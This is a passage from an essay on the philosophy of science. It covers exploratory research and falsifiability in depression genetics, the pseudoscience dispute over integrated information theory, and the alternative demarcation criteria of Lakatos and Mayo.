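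### What an association leaves open

An association means that a variant is more common in people with depression. Depression cannot have caused the variant, since it does not change the DNA someone was born with. But the variant may have no effect itself and only sit near one that does. The 2025 scan linked fewer than half of its regions to any particular gene, and the methods for identifying the responsible gene mostly gave different results.

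The gene with the strongest association, *DRD2*, makes a receptor for dopamine, another chemical that carries signals in the brain, though one method scored its neighbour, *NCAM1*, very slightly higher. *DRD2* had been one of the 18 candidates. A random pick of 18 genes would have had about a one in a thousand chance of including the strongest of the 18,737 that the team assessed. Nobody proposed that comparison until the result was in, which weakens it as evidence for the old method. Border and colleagues had found that the candidates as a group did no better than other genes.

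Even a gene that is truly associated with depression may affect it only indirectly. According to Gray, the adolescent data suggest that early puberty and smoking may contribute to depression. A variant that makes people more likely to smoke could appear in a scan for depression without directly affecting mood. The results also depend on how researchers decide who has depression. Only 4 per cent of the effective sample in the 2025 scan came from studies that used clinical interviews, while 27 per cent came from people who reported their own diagnosis. One variant had a clear association in the self-report studies and almost none in the others, so it may be related more to how people describe themselves than to the illness.

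Scans therefore produce leads about causes that other kinds of research have to follow up. The 2025 paper says that the mechanisms of depression "remain largely unidentified".

### "Take pencil and paper"

Popper once began a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. In *Science* he uses the story to show that nobody can simply observe, because an observer always judges what is worth noticing by some question or interest. He also describes a man who spent his life writing down everything he noticed and left his notes to the Royal Society as evidence for future scientists, and he concludes that observations, unlike beetles, are not worth collecting.

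Genome scans do not conflict with this. The geneticists began with a question, and they had to decide what counted as depression, which differences in DNA to measure and how to compare people with depression to people without it. A follower of Popper could go further and say that each scan tests a million hypotheses, each stating that a particular variant is equally common in both groups. This is formally correct, but nobody proposed those hypotheses to explain depression. Geneticists run the scan because they expect some of the hypotheses to be false and want to know which.

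Popper thought that scientists invent theories and then test them, and that a theory's origin has no bearing on its merits. In the opening chapter of his 1934 book, he left the question of how people think of theories to psychologists and said that the logic of science begins once there is a theory to examine. Philosophers call this the distinction between discovery and justification. On this view, exploratory research is harmless, but there is no reason to prefer a careful genome scan to a dream or a lucky guess as a source of ideas.

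### Glass and resin

The historian of science Friedrich Steinle thinks that philosophers neglected experiments because of this attitude. In *Exploratives Experimentieren* he complains that Popper gave the theory of experiment only two paragraphs in the 1934 book and treated experiment as the "handmaid of theory", used only to answer theorists' questions. Few philosophers objected before the 1980s. In *Entering New Fields*, Steinle (1997) used the term "exploratory experimentation" for a different kind of experiment, which scientists use when they have no theory of a subject or even suitable concepts for describing it. Beauchemin and Staley note that Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent introduced the term independently at about the same time.

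One of Steinle's examples is Charles Dufay, who took up electricity in Paris in 1733. According to *Sparks and Lightning*, Dufay set out to find which substances become electrified when rubbed. He found that nearly all do, apart from metals and things too soft or fluid to rub. Experimenters already knew that glass and resin rods worked for the same demonstrations. According to Linda Hall Library, Dufay was the first to notice that the resin rod attracted bits of chaff that the glass rod repelled. In a passage that Whewell quotes, Dufay concluded that there are two kinds of electricity, each of which repels itself and attracts the other. Physicists now call them positive and negative charge.

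In *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, Elliott (2007) finds four characteristics in Steinle's account of exploratory experimentation. Experimenters vary the conditions systematically. They look for regularities of the form "if this, then that". They often have to revise their concepts or form new ones. They also try to reduce the apparatus to only what the effect requires, so that the regularity is easy to see.

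The point about concepts is the most damaging to Popper. Before Dufay, experimenters could not have tested whether amber had the same kind of electricity as glass, because they did not distinguish two kinds. Somebody had to find the distinction before anyone could state the hypothesis. Once stated, Dufay's rule was falsifiable, since two rubbed glass rods that attracted each other would contradict it.

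Popper could answer that Dufay must have expected something, or he would not have noticed what the resin rod did. This is probably true, and Steinle does not need to deny it. Elliott points out that even in Steinle's examples the experimenters sometimes had a fairly clear idea of the effect they wanted to produce, such as an electric current from a moving magnet, but did not know when it would occur. Popper was right that an observer needs a question, but it need not be whether a particular theory is true.

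Systematic exploration also did not show scientists which theory to accept. After Hans Christian Ørsted discovered in 1820 that electricity and magnetism interact, André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday both explored the effect. According to the publisher's description of Steinle's book on them, they arrived at incompatible theories, one of forces acting at a distance and the other of fields.

Research on whether very small particles are poisonous, Elliott's own subject, still uses the method. Toxicologists usually measure a dose by its mass. When they varied the size and number of the particles, they found that a smaller mass could do as much harm or more if its total surface area was greater. Mass was the wrong measure, and they could have tested hypotheses about it for years without learning why the results disagreed.

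In *Exploratory Experiments*, Franklin (2005) argues that instruments which measure many things at once lead biologists towards exploration because they make it efficient. When one chip can measure thousands of genes, biologists have little reason to pick out a few in advance. Genome scans extend this approach to people, but geneticists cannot swap people's variants to see who becomes depressed, the way Dufay could swap a glass rod for a resin one and watch what changed.

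### Twenty patterns

Exploration is risky because anyone who tests enough patterns will find one by chance. The table assumes that none of the patterns is real, that the tests are independent and that the researcher uses a 5 per cent significance threshold.

| Patterns tried | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% |

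A researcher can easily test twenty combinations without meaning to. For a single candidate gene, she might look at two variants, five kinds of stress and two measures of depression. If she reports only the combination that gave a positive result, readers will assume it belongs in the first row of the table, when it belongs in the third. Much of the candidate-gene literature may have been this kind of exploration presented as hypothesis testing. Genome scans test far more patterns, but geneticists count them all and set the significance threshold accordingly.

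In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, for "hypothesising after the results are known", to describe finding a pattern and then writing as though one had predicted it. Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data, so that readers can tell which results were predicted. Researchers may still explore the data, as long as they say so.

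Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, support openness but think this division holds exploration to too low a standard. They criticise an influential 2012 paper by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues. That paper accepts that a significance test is "wonky" when researchers run it on the data that suggested the hypothesis, yet allows such tests if the researchers call them exploratory. Feest and Devezer see no reason why misusing statistics should lead to discoveries. They remark that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or proper equipment. The statistician John Tukey, who established exploratory data analysis as a subject, recommended drawing graphs and describing the data thoroughly, without significance tests. He wanted analysts to report ordinary and negative patterns as well as surprising ones.

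The depression scans support them. A geneticist who tested a million variants at the 5 per cent threshold and published the best fifty as "exploratory" would be honest, but the list would be nearly worthless. Readers who see the label know not to treat a result as a successful prediction, but to judge the result they also need to know how many hypotheses the researcher tested.

### Testing too early

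Anne Scheel and colleagues argued in 2021 that psychologists should spend less time testing hypotheses and more time on description and exploration beforehand. In their view, many hypotheses in psychology are not ready to be tested, because researchers have not yet defined their concepts, checked that they can measure them, or found out under what conditions an effect should appear. When a prediction fails, nobody can tell whether the hypothesis was wrong or the measurement was bad. This is a severe form of Duhem's problem, since a psychologist may rely on dozens of assumptions that nobody has examined.

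*Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate* similarly argues that most published experiments are not ready for replication, and that researchers first need either a precise theory or a systematic exploration of the conditions.

Candidate genes fit this diagnosis quite well. Researchers had a plausible biological reason for choosing the serotonin gene, but they did not know how large an effect to expect or which kinds of stress should matter. A failed replication therefore did little to refute the hypothesis, since the next group could try another kind of stress. The scans showed how small the effects of common variants are, and so how many people a fair test would need. If Scheel and colleagues are right, people who care about falsification should want more exploration, because it makes hypotheses easier to refute. But a researcher can always use this argument to put off a test by saying that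 the theory needs more preparation.

### Mercury and the stock market

Under Popper's logical definition, forming a hypothesis after the results are known does not make it unfalsifiable, because its potential falsifiers are the same whenever someone proposes it. Kerr wrote that such hypotheses fail Popper's criterion, though he added "at least in a narrow, temporal sense". Such a hypothesis does lack corroboration, because the data a researcher used to build it have not yet tested it.

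Einstein, however, explained Mercury's extra motion long after astronomers had measured it, and few people hold that against him, because his equations contained no number he could adjust to fit the measurement. The researcher with twenty combinations, by contrast, could have come up with an explanation for almost any of them.

Chen (2025), in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, gives a mathematical argument that it is often better to look at the data first. Suppose that a theory rules out some ideas and leaves others open, for example ideas about which shares to buy. Each idea *i* has a true quality μᵢ, but researchers can observe only

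mᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is a random error. Someone who theorises before seeing the data picks one of the permitted ideas at random. Someone who theorises afterwards picks the one with the highest measured quality and then explains why it is good.

Suppose the theory permits 100 ideas, and their true qualities and the measurement errors both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An idea picked before measuring has an average of 0 for both true and measured quality. The idea with the best measurement will score about 3.5 on average, but about half of that is luck, so its true quality is about 1.8. A researcher who looks at the measurements before choosing therefore exaggerates the result but finds a much better idea.

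Chen assumes that the theory excludes some ideas and that new data will eventually show how good the chosen idea is. Under these assumptions, post-hoc theorising is compatible with Popper's criterion, because the theory can still fail.

In a fuller version of the model, some theories are better guides than others. If theorists have to commit themselves before seeing the data, bad theories are more likely to fail, which Chen calls Darwinian learning. If they look at the data first, they can improve their ideas, which he calls statistical learning, but a well-chosen result can make a bad theory look good. The better policy depends on which effect is larger. Chen thinks that in economics, with its huge datasets and mature theories, it is usually better to look first. In one comparison, investment strategies from peer-reviewed papers did no better after publication than strategies a computer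 had found by searching past data.

The model suits investors better than geneticists. An investor wants the best available strategy and loses little if its past returns were exaggerated. Someone developing a drug needs to know whether a gene affects depression at all, and choosing the best of a hundred candidates doesn't help if none of them does. Investors also get new share prices every day to test a strategy against, whereas researchers were still building on the best-known claim about the serotonin gene, made in 2003, when Border and colleagues published their results sixteen years later.

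### A study and a field

The requirement that science be falsifiable can apply to each study or to a field over time. It is too strong a requirement for each study. The people who drew the star chart that Galle used to find Neptune were not testing a theory about planets, yet it would be odd to say that only Galle was doing science.

Popper's criterion is easier to defend if we apply it to what a study reports. The chart showed no star at a certain place, and Galle could see a point of light there now. Likewise, a genome scan reports that certain variants are more common in people with depression, and other geneticists can find that they are not. Others can contradict either result whether or not the researchers predicted it.

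The demand is more reasonable when applied to a field, though people can read it too strictly. Elliott reports that, according to the philosopher Ken Waters, classical genetics was organised largely by its methods for investigating new phenomena rather than by any central theory. A field can therefore succeed without spending most of its time on tests. But if geneticists never checked their discoveries in new samples, they could not tell real associations from false ones caused by errors in matching people's ancestry, and later work would build on both.

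Candidate-gene researchers went wrong even though their hypotheses were falsifiable. They tested them constantly, but in samples too small for a negative result to count against a hypothesis, and they published the successes. The adolescent scan has now identified 38 genes that seem to differ from those found for depression at all ages. Gray quotes Alex Kwong, one of the researchers, as saying that the variants predicted adolescent depression in several independent populations. That is a good start, but more than 96 per cent of the participants had European ancestry, so the next step is to test whether the results hold for people of other ancestries.

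## Integrated information theory and the charge of pseudoscience

Researchers who study consciousness disagree about whether integrated information theory (IIT), one of their best-known theories, is science. In September 2023, 124 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers signed an open letter that called it pseudoscience. A few months earlier, a team that included IIT's main supporters had announced that one of the theory's predictions had failed.

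### From experience to phi

Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed the theory in 2004. He starts with experience, whereas most researchers start with the brain and look for activity that accompanies consciousness. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, list six properties that the current version attributes to every experience: it exists, exists for its own subject, is this one and not another, forms a single whole, has definite limits, and has parts that relate to each other. Tononi and his colleagues ask what a physical system must be like to have matching properties. They conclude that consciousness is identical with a certain kind of causal structure, and they use a quantity called phi to measure how integrated a system is.

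Suppose two switches can each be on or off, and every second each switch copies the other. Someone who knows both settings can work out both settings a second later, but someone who knows only one switch's setting cannot predict what that switch will do next. The pair is integrated because cutting the connections would destroy all the information the present settings carry about the next ones. If each switch copied itself instead, there would be no connection to cut, and phi for the pair would be zero. Phi would also be zero if one switch affected the other but not the reverse. The real formula covers the past as well as the future and compares many ways of dividing the system, but the idea is similar.

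When sets of elements overlap, only the set with the highest phi is conscious. Tononi and his colleagues think that in people this set is probably in the back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

Barrett and colleagues explain that, under the theory, conscious systems fill all of space, though nearly all of them have almost no experience. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that phi grows without limit as a grid of simple logic gates gets larger, even when every gate is inactive. Barrett and colleagues reply that such a grid would have only an unchanging experience of empty space. Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, add that a counterintuitive prediction does not refute a theory, because nobody can independently find out what a grid experiences. This is true, but it also means that nobody can check the prediction.

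### The letter and the replies

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who supports IIT, bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find the brain's signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in June 2023, at a New York event where researchers also presented an experiment comparing IIT with a rival theory. According to Forskning & Framsteg, a Swedish science magazine, the neuroscientist Megan Peters was angry that journalists called IIT "leading" or "well-established" when dozens of theories exist. Her former mentor Hakwan Lau began drafting a protest.

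The signatories objected that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, which imply that even plants might be slightly conscious. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) reports that they also feared the theory could harm clinical and ethical decisions if people took it seriously. "As researchers, we have a duty to protect the public from scientific misinformation," they wrote.

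The letter did not clearly define pseudoscience. In Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, Lau describes it as something "not very scientifically supported" that is passed off as scientifically established. By this definition, a falsifiable theory could be pseudoscience just because its supporters exaggerated the evidence. Lau added that some of his co-authors instead considered IIT pseudoscience because its core assumptions are untestable.

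ScienceAlert reports that Chalmers compared the word "pseudoscience" to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". The philosopher of science James Ladyman told the journalist Clare Wilson that IIT looked like a serious attempt to understand consciousness, and that exaggerated claims by some people did not make it pseudoscience. Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, had just published a book that discusses the theory's failures, but he still defended IIT in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, where he objected to a panel of experts deciding such debates by declaration. Liad Mudrik, who helped lead the experiment, answered the complaint about testing by saying, "Not only did we test it, we managed to falsify one of its predictions."

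The two sides continued the argument in *Nature Neuroscience* in spring 2025. The critics now relied less on publicity and argued that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) replied that the theory explains consciousness in "objective, testable terms" and has decades of mathematical and experimental work behind it. They dismissed the original letter as having "much fervor and little fact", according to The New York Times (2025). They also said the attack exposed a crisis in the dominant view, which ties consciousness to the functions a system computes. Even if they are right, a crisis in a rival view would not make IIT testable.

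### Predictions agreed in advance

The experiment was an adversarial collaboration, in which scientists with opposing theories design a test together. It tested IIT against global neuronal workspace theory, developed by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues. They think that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this. Both camps agreed on and registered in advance the predictions, what would count as failure and how to interpret the outcomes. Neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data in several laboratories.

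*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the results. The researchers studied 256 people. They measured blood flow in the brain with fMRI in 120 of them and the brain's magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Everyone watched for a few targets among easily visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers wanted to know where and when the brain carried information about what people saw.

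| Question | IIT's prediction | Result | Workspace prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the information? | Mostly at the back | Yes | Also in the prefrontal cortex | For a picture's category, but hardly for its orientation |
| How does it last? | Steady activity at the back while the picture stays on | Yes for category, no for orientation | A prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Only the burst at the start |
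| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture stays on | Only briefly | The prefrontal cortex and areas at the back, briefly | Not by the agreed measure, but yes by an exploratory one |

In the patients, a computer used activity at the back of the brain to tell whether someone was looking at a face or an object, and it was right more than 95 per cent of the time. It was right about 70 per cent of the time when it used prefrontal activity, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. Ferrante and colleagues consider this the most serious problem for the workspace theory, because the same region had responded strongly when the pictures appeared.

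IIT's pass on the test of steady activity rested on 25 of 657 electrodes. The agreed criteria were lenient, since success with any one feature of the pictures was enough to avoid failure, so a pass is weaker evidence for a theory and a failure is stronger evidence against it. IIT's biggest failure was the lack of sustained synchrony between areas at the back of the brain. The electrodes could have missed it, because only 12 were in the early visual areas where the researchers needed to look, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, but the magnetic recordings did not show it either. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes those recordings, which others can now reanalyse.

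In comments published with the results, each camp emphasised its successes. Tononi, Koch and Melanie Boly thought the strong results from the back of the cortex supported their view that consciousness does not need the prefrontal cortex. They suggested that sparse electrodes might explain the missing synchrony. Dehaene's camp pointed to the prefrontal burst at the start and to the brief connections found in the exploratory analysis. Oscar Ferrante told The New York Times that "both theories are incomplete", while Lau saw no sign that the results had affected either theory.

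The psychologist Joel Snyder, another critic of IIT, objected that other theories could have produced the same predictions. He is right about most of the predictions that IIT passed. Several theories place visual consciousness at the back of the brain, and IIT's supporters had agreed beforehand that the prediction about the information's location was not critical for them. But Ferrante and colleagues say that the prediction about synchrony, which IIT failed, is more distinctive of the theory.

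### The identity and the brain

To get from "consciousness is integrated information" to a prediction about synchrony, Tononi and his colleagues also had to assume that the conscious part of the brain is at the back and that it would produce a steady rhythm that electrodes could detect. As with Uranus and Mercury, the failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which.

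Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that theorists could respond to bad results by changing their claims about the brain while keeping the core. Mudrik and the signatories can therefore both be right, because the team refuted a hypothesis about the brain, while the letter was about integrated information theory's identity claim.

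The philosopher Niccolò Negro, drawing on Imre Lakatos, has proposed judging such tests by whether the theorists made the prediction before the evidence was in, how closely it is tied to the structure of the theory, and how bold it was. The synchrony prediction does well on the first point and fairly well on boldness, but it is less closely tied to the theory's core, since Tononi could give up the assumption about rhythms without changing the mathematics. Under Popper's rule, that would be acceptable if his new account of the brain were more testable. He would not meet this condition by saying only that the synchrony must occur somewhere, but he could by saying that it occurs among single neurons, too finely for these electrodes to detect, because researchers can record from single neurons in animals.

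*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the experiment's more important lesson is about measurement. It notes that several theories share some of the predictions. If so, researchers would still lack a measurement for which the theories clearly predict different results, even if theorists behaved better.

### Two robots

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) try to show in *The Unfolding Argument* that no experiment could support the identity. Their argument depends on the difference between systems with loops, in which signals return to where they started, and systems in which signals only move forward. According to IIT, phi is always zero in systems without loops.

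A circuit with a loop can keep track of whether someone has pressed a button an odd or even number of times by feeding its latest answer back into itself. A chain of a hundred stages, each passing its answer to the next, can do the same for up to a hundred presses. Engineers call replacing the loop with a chain "unfolding". The chain needs many more parts and would have to be longer to handle more presses, but nobody who saw only the button and the answers could tell the two circuits apart during the first hundred presses.

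The argument goes as follows:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that depend on what people report.
2. For any system with loops, there is a system without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, as closely as anyone likes.
3. No experiment can tell these two systems apart without looking inside them.
4. Looking inside does not show which one is conscious, because the link between inner workings and consciousness is what scientists are trying to discover.
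5. If the reports of both systems count as evidence, IIT is false, because it denies consciousness to one of them. If its supporters reject the reports of the system without loops, no evidence could show that they are wrong.

Doerig and colleagues imagine two small robots built in this way. They also mention real networks, some with loops and some without, that programmers trained to play Atari video games better than people. IIT implies that the two kinds of network differ in consciousness, but nothing in how they play could show whether the theory is right.

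### What the defenders answered

Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun rejected the restriction on looking at internal structure. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they think it fair to use what is known about a person's internal structure when comparing a person with a machine. One defence of this view is that each of us knows that we are conscious and other people have brains much like ours, so we have a reason to trust their reports that does not apply to a robot. Researchers could then test IIT on people and use it to judge machines. *When philosophical nuance matters* also criticises the unfolding argument for relying on a restrictive idea of which functions matter to a theory of consciousness.

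This is a reasonable answer about robots, but the problem can also arise inside a person. As Barrett and colleagues note, IIT implies that inactive parts of a system can contribute to experience. If an experimenter disabled some neurons that were not going to fire anyway, the rest of the brain would carry on exactly as before, and the person would say the same things. But the brain's causal structure would change, so according to IIT the person's experience could change too. If it did, defenders would have to say that a healthy person's report had missed a change in her own experience.

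In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) similarly argue that IIT makes consciousness a by-product with no effect on what anyone says. If so, we cannot trust reports about experience, yet the theory's six starting properties depend on them. The claim that consciousness has no effect goes too far, because loops in the brain may cause our reports even if a system without loops could produce the same words. In the same way, gears move the hands of a mechanical clock even though an electronic clock can show the same time. The worry about disabled neurons remains, because in that case the change in experience would have no effect on the report.

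Kleiner and Hoel show that most other theories face the same difficulty. Let *o* be all the data about some system. A theory uses part of the data, such as brain activity, to predict a set of possible experiences, pred(*o*). Researchers use another part, usually reports, to infer an experience, inf(*o*). The theory fails if the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones:

inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*).

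The system could be replaced with one that gives the same reports but works differently inside. The experience inferred from the reports would stay the same while the theory's prediction changed, so for some replacement the two would disagree. If predictions and reports can vary independently, every theory that predicts anything much about experience from inner workings is already false. A theorist can avoid this by making consciousness depend strictly on reports or behaviour, but then prediction and inference can never disagree, and the theory is unfalsifiable. Kleiner and Hoel think the workspace theory arguably tends towards such strict dependence.

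Their result makes it hard to single out IIT as pseudoscience on these grounds. It also does not prove all these theories false, because one can refuse to trust the reports of an unfamiliar machine. The robots do show that behaviour cannot decide between IIT and a rival that agrees with it about people but disagrees about machines, which is a weaker conclusion than that IIT is unfalsifiable. If people's reports are generally reliable, IIT could still be refuted by someone who was awake and describing a rich scene while phi in her brain was lower than in dreamless sleep.

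### A number nobody can calculate

Nobody can look for such a person, because nobody can calculate phi for a brain. Barrett and colleagues argue that more computing power alone would not solve this. The formula uses the probability of each possible next state of a system given only its present state. This works for small model circuits that keep no other record of their past. But in the usual descriptions of a brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formula has no single answer. The theory also requires searching through every way of dividing the brain into units and time into steps, and nobody has worked out how to do this.

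Researchers therefore use substitutes, the most successful of which is the perturbational complexity index. To calculate it, they send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record how varied the electrical response is. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, the response is simple and stays near the site of the pulse, while in people who are awake it is more varied and spreads further. Doctors have used the index to assess patients with brain injuries.

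Supporters of IIT have described measures like this as approximations to phi. Barrett and colleagues object that an approximation must come with a limit on how wrong it can be, as Newton's theory does when engineers use it instead of Einstein's to plot a rocket's path. The index is only a proxy, as a country's economic output is for its standard of living. In simple models, different proxies for phi often move in opposite directions. If one of them gave the wrong result in a sleeping patient, a supporter could blame the proxy rather than the theory.

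This problem for the identity is more immediate than the one the robots pose, because it affects ordinary experiments on people. A claim about the level of phi in someone's brain has no definite meaning yet, so no observation can contradict it. But the critics went too far in 2025 when they called the core claims untestable even in principle, because mathematicians may find a better definition. Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether mathematicians will find one.

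Barrett and colleagues distinguish "strong" IIT, which identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities everywhere in the universe, from "weak" IIT, which looks for links between consciousness and integration in particular experiments. Weak IIT is falsifiable, and if the hypotheses about the brain count as part of it, Ferrante and colleagues have falsified one. Strong IIT is closer to what Popper called a metaphysical research programme. It has guided useful research, since Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone developing the index without some version of the theory.

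Neither description amounts to pseudoscience in Popper's logical sense, since he did not think metaphysics was fake science. Lau's definition fits better when supporters use results from weak IIT as evidence for strong IIT, or call a proxy an approximation. Critics can correct these exaggerations one by one, as Barrett and colleagues do, without using the word "pseudoscience", which Laudan wanted to drop.

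Tononi and Koch have also agreed to further tests of integrated information theory. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, sets out experiments on monkeys and mice. Popper asked scientists to say in advance what would count against their theories, and Tononi and Koch have now done so more than once for the theory's hypotheses about the brain. Monkeys and mice cannot describe what they see, however, so the researchers will have to infer it from behaviour.

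## Criteria proposed in place of falsifiability

Some philosophers who want to replace Popper's criterion judge a theory by its evidence or its successes, while others judge the people who promote it. Critics of integrated information theory differed in a similar way. Hakwan Lau called it pseudoscience because he thought its supporters had exaggerated the evidence, but some people who signed the letter with him objected that nobody could test it. Larry Laudan wanted philosophers to stop looking for a criterion, but they have kept proposing new ones.

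Astrology, natural selection and string theory are good cases for comparing the proposals because Popper's criterion has trouble with each. It counts astrologers' claims as scientific, Popper himself once used it against natural selection, and nobody can carry out the experiments that would refute string theory.

### Research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, applied the criterion to research programmes instead of single hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls the result a "radical revision" of Popper's criterion. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos said that the great achievements of science are typically research programmes. A programme has a *hard core* of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation.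 When a prediction fails, they instead revise the *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses around the hard core. They also share a set of techniques for solving problems.

To judge a programme, one looks at how its theories have changed:

1. Identify the hard core and the successive changes to the protective belt.
2. See whether the new versions predict facts that nobody expected. If they do, the programme is theoretically progressive.
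3. See whether some of those predictions have come true. If they have, it is empirically progressive.
4. If supporters change the belt only to fit facts they already know, the programme is degenerating.

Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that the comet of 1682 would return. Lakatos greatly exaggerated when he said that Halley calculated the time to the minute, but the comet did reappear at the end of 1758, about when Halley expected it. Marxists, by contrast, explained their failed predictions afterwards, for example by producing a theory of imperialism to account for why workers had not become poorer.

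Lakatos thought that a failed prediction does not condemn a research programme, because every programme has unsolved problems from the start. He remarked that some Newtonians would have been as baffled as some Marxists if asked what would make them give up their theory. In his story of a planet that strays from its predicted path, the physicist may look for a cloud of dust without being unscientific, but his programme degenerates if all such searches fail.

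Astrology is an easy case. Astrologers have kept the idea that the sky at birth shapes a person's life. They did not predict Uranus or Neptune, but gave both planets meanings after astronomers found them. The precise predictions they did make, in tests run by Carlson and by Clearer Thinking, failed.

Natural selection does well by Lakatos's criterion, though the criterion undervalues much of the evidence for it. Biologists have confirmed new predictions, such as the one about birds and dark moths. But Lakatos said that only "dramatic, unexpected, stunning predictions" really count, and Darwin argued largely from facts that naturalists already knew, such as where species live. By the same standard, Einstein should get little credit for explaining Mercury's motion. Some of Lakatos's followers later counted a known fact as new if nobody had used it to construct the theory. This change gives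 Einstein credit for Mercury, but it requires finding out how a theorist arrived at a theory.

String theory shows how hard it is to decide when a programme is degenerating. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder complains that experimental results bearing on such theories have become rare or non-existent over three decades, while theorists argue about whose theory is prettier. Bárdos and Tuboly (2025), who report her complaint in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, comment that this looks like a typical degenerating programme. But Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes, which may need decades to produce results, and he held that refuting a theory requires a better one. String theorists have been working on gravity since 1974. Physicists waited 48 years for the Higgs boson and almost a century to detect gravitational waves directly.

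Lakatos set no time limit for a degenerating programme to recover, so we can say only that it is degenerating at present. He accepted this, and said people may honestly stay with such a programme and try to revive it, as long as they keep its record public. By that standard, an astrologer who admits all of astrology's failures and hopes for better results is doing nothing wrong. Lakatos's method works best for judging a programme's past, and is little help to a physics department deciding whom to hire.

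### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo judges single claims by how hard it was for them to pass their tests. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, states two conditions that data must meet to support a hypothesis H:

- H agrees with the data.
- If H were false, it would very probably not have passed the test so well.

She calls the probability in the second condition the severity of the test. It measures how well the test would have exposed an error, and is not the probability that H is true.

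Mayo (2018), in *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests*, gives the example of a plant that must keep the average temperature of its discharge water at or below 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Inspectors take 100 readings. Single readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the average of 100 has a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1 degree. Suppose their average is 152. The severity for the claim "the true average is above 150" is the probability that inspectors would get an average below 152 if the true average were exactly 150. Since 152 is two standard deviations above 150, that probability is about 98 per cent. The same calculation gives the other rows.

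| Claim about the true average | Severity if the readings average 152 |
|---|---|
| Above 150 | 0.98 |
| Above 151 | 0.84 |
| Above 152 | 0.50 |
| Above 153 | 0.16 |

The readings are good evidence that the water is too warm, but poor evidence that it is above 153, which would be an emergency in Mayo's example. If the readings instead averaged 151, the excess over 150 would not be significant, but this would not show that the plant is safe. The severity for "the true average is at most 150" would be only 0.16, because a plant right at the limit would give an average above 151 only 16 per cent of the time.

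Severity also depends on how researchers arrived at their hypothesis. Someone who tries twenty patterns at the 5 per cent threshold has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive, so the claim to have found a real pattern has a severity of only 0.36. Mayo makes this argument against Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who measure evidence by the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The Bayes factor is the same whether the researcher tried one pattern or twenty.

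Mayo also objects that a Bayes factor can strongly favour a claim that nobody has tested well. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the Bayes factor for "90 per cent of swans are white" against that hypothesis is infinite. But the same swan does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that 30 or 60 per cent of swans are white. A Bayesian can avoid this problem by comparing every possible percentage, and Mayo accepts that her objection applies to Bayes factor tests, not to Bayesian methods in general.

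Her approach describes Carlson's astrology experiment more exactly than "falsified" does. The astrologers made 40 correct choices out of 116. The claim that they choose correctly less than half the time passes with a severity above 0.999, but the severity falls to about 0.87 for "less than 40 per cent of the time" and about 0.5 for "less than 35 per cent". The experiment was therefore a severe test of what Carlson's advisers had predicted, but not of whether astrologers have some very slight ability. The astrologers who found the time of John Lennon's death in his chart tested nothing severely, since they would probably have found any other time there too.

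Biologists have severely tested many claims about natural selection, such as Luria and Delbrück's claim that resistant bacteria arise by chance mutation. Calculating a severity for the whole theory is much harder, because one would need to know how probable the evidence would be if the theory were false, and the alternatives include some that nobody has thought of. Mayo does not claim that a significant result severely tests a large scientific theory. Biologists have to build the case for natural selection from many smaller tests, partly by informal judgment.

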